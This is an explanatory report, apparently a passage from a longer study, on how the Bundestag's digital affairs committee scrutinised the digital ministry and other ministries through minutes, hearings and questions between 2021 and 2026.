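The government spread its digital projects across several ministries. According to Bitkom, the digital industry's association, the interior ministry was responsible for 80 of the 334 projects, the research ministry for 57, the economics ministry for 46 and the digital and transport ministry (BMDV) for 45. If each project went to the committee that matched its ministry, the digital committee would lead on about one in seven.

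Sharing the work between committees makes practical sense. The health committee led on half of the 24 advisory items on 4 December 2024, including health apps, telemedicine and long-term care insurance. Members who deal with doctors and insurers every week are better placed to judge these subjects than a committee of digital specialists. The argument is weaker for rules on platforms, data or digital identity, which affect many fields without clearly belonging to any of them. The Bundestag gave the digital committee the lead on these.

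The government's own IT was the hardest subject to assign. The interior committee knew the authorities that had to use it, but the technical problems were much the same in every ministry, which was a reason to give it to the digital committee. The Bundestag left it with the interior committee, so the digital committee could only advise on one of the largest digital tasks the state had set itself.

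## How it oversaw the Digital Ministry, from the minutes

Committee members questioned the BMDV's minister, Volker Wissing, and his officials about broadband, platform law and the government's digital strategy. Several complained that nobody was clearly in charge of digital policy. In reply to one question, Wissing promised to consult the committee, but the minutes contain no clear case of a policy changing because of members' questions.

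### A ministry with part of the job

On 8 December 2021 Chancellor Olaf Scholz renamed the transport ministry by decree and redistributed digital tasks across the government. The CDU/CSU summarised the decree in the preface to 62 written questions, which the government answered in March 2022 in Bundestag paper 20/1173, *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung*. The renamed ministry (BMDV) gained telecommunications and general digital policy from the economics ministry, and operational digital projects from the Chancellery. It lost computer games to the economics ministry. The interior ministry took over strategic control of the federal government's own IT from the Chancellery.

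Few staff moved between ministries. The economics ministry sent 38 people to the BMDV and received four in return, while the Chancellery was still negotiating its transfers. Two BMDV departments worked on digital subjects, five on particular forms of transport and one on general transport policy.

Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, each minister runs their own department independently. Wissing therefore had no authority over his colleagues' projects, even though his ministry, the BMDV, led the digital strategy.

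| Task | Lead ministry, March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Digital strategy | BMDV |
| Digital Services Act | BMDV |
| EU rules on digital identity | BMDV |
| Digital identity in Germany, overall | Interior |
| Pilot projects for digital identity | Economic Affairs |
| AI Act | Economic Affairs and Justice |
| National AI strategy | Research, Economic Affairs and Labour |
| Consolidation of federal IT | Interior (services) and Finance (operations) |
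| Staff and money of the Federal Network Agency | Economic Affairs |

More than three months into the term, the government had not decided which ministry would lead on data policy. A committee scrutinising digital identity as a whole had to question at least three ministries.

The committee also shared oversight of the BMDV with the transport committee. The founding motion had left open which of them would handle digital infrastructure, and in practice the digital committee did. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 32. Sitzung* (2023) covers a report on broadband funding, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2023) lists the network regulator's statutory report on mobile coverage. Railways stayed with the transport committee. When CDU/CSU proposed reorganising the national railway company, Deutsche Bahn, the digital committee was one of five advisory committees. It had to postpone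 the motion in both November and December 2023 because the transport committee had withdrawn its request for the advisory committees' votes.

### What the committee could compel

Article 43 of the Basic Law allows the Bundestag and its committees to require any member of the government to attend. A summons needs a majority, which the coalition held for most of the term. The committee seems to have relied on invitations, since its agendas list visiting ministers as guests. Ministers usually came, including Wissing and, in March 2023, the health minister, Karl Lauterbach. But the housing minister, Klara Geywitz, cancelled at short notice on 15 November 2023, the day the constitutional court struck down a supplementary budget. According to the Bundestag minutes, Rößner postponed the item and hoped Geywitz would soon offer another date.

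The committee routinely used government reports to oversee the ministry. It chose a subject by self-referral, a ministry sent a minister or official to introduce it, and the parliamentary groups took turns asking questions. At the end the committee usually took note of the report, which did not oblige the government to act. On 13 December 2023, before Wissing had begun to speak, Rößner announced that the committee would take note of his report.

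Questions have more legal force. Under constitutional court rulings, the government must in principle answer questions from members of parliament, but it can still answer them badly. Paper 20/1173 gives the same two general sentences in reply to 19 of CDU/CSU's 62 questions, including 16 that asked which digital subjects each ministry or the Chancellery would handle. Parliamentary groups, rather than committees, submit written questions of this kind, but ministers could be just as brief or evasive in committee.

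The opposition had a stronger right to hear experts. Under § 70 of the rules of procedure, a lead committee must hold a public hearing on a referred item if a quarter of its members demand one. CDU/CSU, with nine of the 34 seats, could do this alone. The right was of little use on the many items where the committee only advised, and a hearing on a subject that had not been referred needed a majority. The committee also held hearings on broad themes; the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2022) announces one on digitalisation and sustainability for 28 November. Experts could decline to attend, as platform companies did in January 2025.

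### 2022: who was in charge?

Wissing visited the committee on 16 February 2022, ten weeks after taking office. The evidence is a captioned Bundestag photograph, *Ausschusssitzung*, which shows him with Rößner at 16:31 that day. The economics ministry's telecommunications staff had formally moved to his ministry the day before, and the committee's agenda included the AfD's motion for a separate digital ministry. The photograph doesn't show whether members asked him about the transfer or the motion.

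The record of the meeting on 6 July 2022 is much fuller. The committee heard the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the government and whose annual report had called for better coordination of digital policy. Thomas Jarzombek of CDU/CSU asked the commission's chair, the economist Uwe Cantner, how the new government had done since then. Cantner replied that not much had happened. He did not think it had been clear who was in charge, though he assumed it should have been the BMDV. The interior ministry, the economics ministry and the Chancellery had recently become involved, and he now expected a digital strategy, about half a year late.

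Cantner's commission had wanted a digital ministry that would bring everything together. Without one, he said, the ministries could have coordinated intensively every week, but that did not seem to have worked either. As a fallback, he suggested a central coordinating office, in the Chancellery or elsewhere, with enough staff to keep an overview. But he praised the economics ministry's draft start-up strategy as clear and well argued, and said other strategies could follow its example.

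Jarzombek then asked how much a minister's commitment mattered, saying that anyone could see how Wissing's speeches were divided between transport and digital subjects. Cantner declined to judge people he did not know well, and pointed out that the war in Ukraine had forced the government to change its priorities. The share of speeches on digital subjects is a weak measure of a minister's interest, since most of the BMDV's departments dealt with transport.

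Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke gave a more specific example. The economics minister, Robert Habeck, had attended the committee earlier that day. She said he had not known that his ministry led the pilot projects for digital identity, although its budget contained 21 million euros for them. Paper 20/1173 confirms that the economics ministry had the lead. The Bundestag extract does not include Habeck's part of the meeting.

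No minister or official spoke during the session with the experts, so the government did not reply to any of this there. In an earlier written answer, the government had defended the division of tasks by arguing that digitalisation affects every ministry. It responded to the complaint about delay with a strategy, which Wissing presented to the plenary on 22 September 2022, eleven weeks after the committee's session (Wissing, 2022, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Verkehr, Dr. Volker Wissing, zur Digitalstrategie*). He noted that Germany ranked only 13th among the 27 EU countries on digitalisation and blamed the previous government.

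The government also set up some of the coordination that Cantner had found lacking. The Digitalministerkonferenz (2024), a conference of the German states' digital ministers, records that Wissing reported in April 2024 that a group of state secretaries steered the strategy politically and an advisory board gave expert input. State secretaries rank directly below ministers, so the group was more senior than the heads of department Cantner had suggested. But it was still a meeting of separate ministries, not the permanent central office Cantner wanted.

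### Wissing answers in December 2023

Wissing's repeated visits let committee members check the minister's claims against his earlier ones. On 13 December 2023 they had at most 45 minutes with him, because he was due at 16:15 and they had to leave for group meetings by 17:00. He reported fast progress on networks, saying that one household in four had a fibre connection, up by half from a year earlier, and that 5G covered 89 per cent of the country's area. Johannes Schätzl of the SPD remembered that Wissing had told the committee 87 per cent in the spring.

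Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU raised the question of who was in charge. He said that the committee had just discussed the AI Act with the economics and justice ministries, and that the digital minister, Wissing, had played no part. He agreed with Wissing's public position on the law but doubted that it had influenced the negotiations.

Wissing rejected this and called the AI Act a particularly unsuitable example. He said he had represented Germany on AI in the G7 and G20 and had proposed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. He added that the ministries coordinated closely and had presented a common position in the EU's telecommunications council the week before. The reply shows that he was active on AI internationally, but Brandl had asked about the negotiations on the AI Act itself, on which Paper 20/1173 had given other ministries the lead.

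Maik Außendorf of the Greens also defended the arrangement. He welcomed the spread of digital expertise across the ministries and claimed that each of the officials present had achieved more than the previous government's minister of state for digitalisation. The comparison was a criticism of CDU/CSU, which had held that post, but it did not address Brandl's complaint about coordination.

Brandl had also asked when the German law on digital services would arrive, since Wissing had told the Bundestag in October that only a few technical details remained. Wissing spoke at length about responsibilities until Brandl reminded him of his question. Wissing then said that the cabinet would approve the bill at one of its next meetings. The bill reached the plenary five weeks later.

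Friendly questions could also go unanswered. Außendorf asked whether a think tank measuring the strategy's effects had produced any first results. Wissing praised the advisory board, and his head of digital policy, Benjamin Brake, described the board's plans for the coming year. Neither mentioned any results, and Außendorf moved on.

### The budget

The committee could only give an opinion on the BMDV's budget, and it might have little time to form one. In an argument earlier in the December meeting, Brandl complained that the committee had voted on budget amendments that were now obsolete and had never voted on their replacements.

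Rößner said the new amendments had arrived two minutes after the committee's previous meeting ended, when everyone had left the video conference. She had sent them to the groups for comment and received no comments. Brandl answered that they had come at 13:30 that day, while the government was taking questions in the plenary, which left no time to study them. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD agreed about the procedure but not about its importance. He said the change separated the 2023 and 2024 budgets and did not affect anything digital.

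If Zimmermann was right, the committee lost little this time, but it had no way to insist on a vote if a future change mattered more. Rößner also thought the procedure was wrong and promised to tell the budget committee that members were unhappy.

The same autumn, the constitutional court's budget ruling put the government's spending plans in doubt. Wissing told the committee that he did not expect it to affect digital policy or digital infrastructure. When Schätzl asked whether he would defend the existing level of funding for gigabit networks, he said yes, but the decision lay with the Bundestag as a whole.

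### What questioning changed

Schätzl also obtained the clearest concession in these minutes, over the BMDV's gigabit funding programme, which subsidises fast connections where companies will not build them on their own. The ministry was reviewing the programme and wanted to base the 2024 funding on the review. It had already discussed first results with the states, local authorities and the industry. Schätzl pointed out that parliament decides the budget and asked how the ministry planned to involve it.

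Wissing answered that the government had to make its own assessment first, but offered to present it to the committee and hear members' views before drawing conclusions. His officials had just described the review without mentioning the committee, so the question probably won it a place in the process. The minutes of that day cannot show whether Wissing kept his word or whether the members' views changed the programme.

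The Bundestag minutes of a session on 1 March 2023 record a weaker commitment. The European Commission was considering whether large online services should help pay for telecommunications networks. Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary at the BMDV, was sceptical. He saw no shortage of money for building networks in Germany and thought a charge could breach net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic equally. He and his questioners largely agreed, but when questioned by Hansjörg Durz of CDU/CSU, he said the government had not commissioned any studies of the consequences. Rößner asked what would happen if the Commission did not assess them either, and Schnorr said the government might then commission its own studies.

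The digital strategy is a less convincing case because, although it appeared soon after the July 2022 session, Cantner already expected it when he spoke. Members of the governing groups could also press ministers privately, and the minutes might not record any concessions they won that way.

### Open and closed meetings

The committee met in private unless it voted to admit the public, which it did for individual agenda items. On 1 March 2023 the majority refused Domscheit-Berg's request about the report on generative AI, as well as her requests to open the entire meeting and the next meeting's report on broadband funding. That day's session on network costs was public, but the discussion of a planned national data institute, which takes up almost as much of the transcript, was private.

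On 15 November 2023, only four of the committee's 30 agenda items were marked as public. Most of the others were papers referred to it for a vote or for noting, so the committee was less secretive than this count suggests. Still, it debated the consolidation of federal IT, one of the government's most expensive digital projects, in closed session.

Some closed debates later became public because the full transcripts from 2023 include private parts of meetings. Without them, the quarrel over the budget amendments would be unknown. For other meetings, the Bundestag published only extracts. Habeck's visit in July 2022, for example, is known from remarks that Jarzombek and Domscheit-Berg made after he had left. The lead members' discussions are even harder to follow, since not even the committee's advisory members received the minutes. The surviving record therefore covers the public questioning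 of ministers better than the private work of reaching agreement.

### The successor since 2025

Bitkom (2024) credited the outgoing government with the BMDV and a strategy that the whole cabinet supported, but recommended a "real" digital ministry with extensive powers and resources because Germany had tried several other arrangements without real success. In 2025, the new CDU/CSU and SPD government separated digital affairs from transport and created a Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger.

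The Bundestag set up a Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation to correspond to the Digital Ministry. In January 2026 the committee had 30 members, 16 of them from the governing groups. Its chair is Durz, who had been deputy chair of the Committee on the Digital Agenda before 2021. Eight of the 30, including Durz and Schätzl, had been full members of the earlier Committee on Digital Affairs in December 2023.

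Wildberger appeared before the committee in public on 14 January 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026). His plans covered fibre networks, a digital wallet due to start on 2 January 2027, and common technical standards for public authorities. Under the previous government, members would have had to question several ministries on these subjects.

Other ministries kept some responsibilities, with the health ministry still leading on electronic patient records and the interior ministry on administrative law. When Ralph Brinkhaus of CDU/CSU asked how the Bundestag could help carry out about 300 modernisation projects, Wildberger, the minister the committee oversaw, asked its members to put pressure on the ministries responsible.

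Wildberger, like Wissing, sometimes avoided direct answers. Sonja Lemke of Die Linke said that a third of the federal administration's AI applications had no risk assessment, and that at least ten had the wrong risk category under the AI Act. When she asked whether he would press for a review, he talked about bias in AI models and the merits of European ones, but did not commit to doing so. Franziska Hoppermann of the CDU/CSU complained that members were using public sessions to produce video clips.

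The same agenda shows that the committee led on two government papers about open data, meaning public data that anyone may reuse. They were a strategy published before the 2021 election and a progress report from the following term. The committee considered both alongside a new report by the federal audit office on the quality of the government's open data, so members could check what the ministries reported against an independent source.

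The new committee has continued to hear government reports in public, including one on a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty, listed in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025). It has also continued to question ministers other than the digital minister. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for 25 March lists a public session with the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, on state modernisation and her ministry's digital plans.
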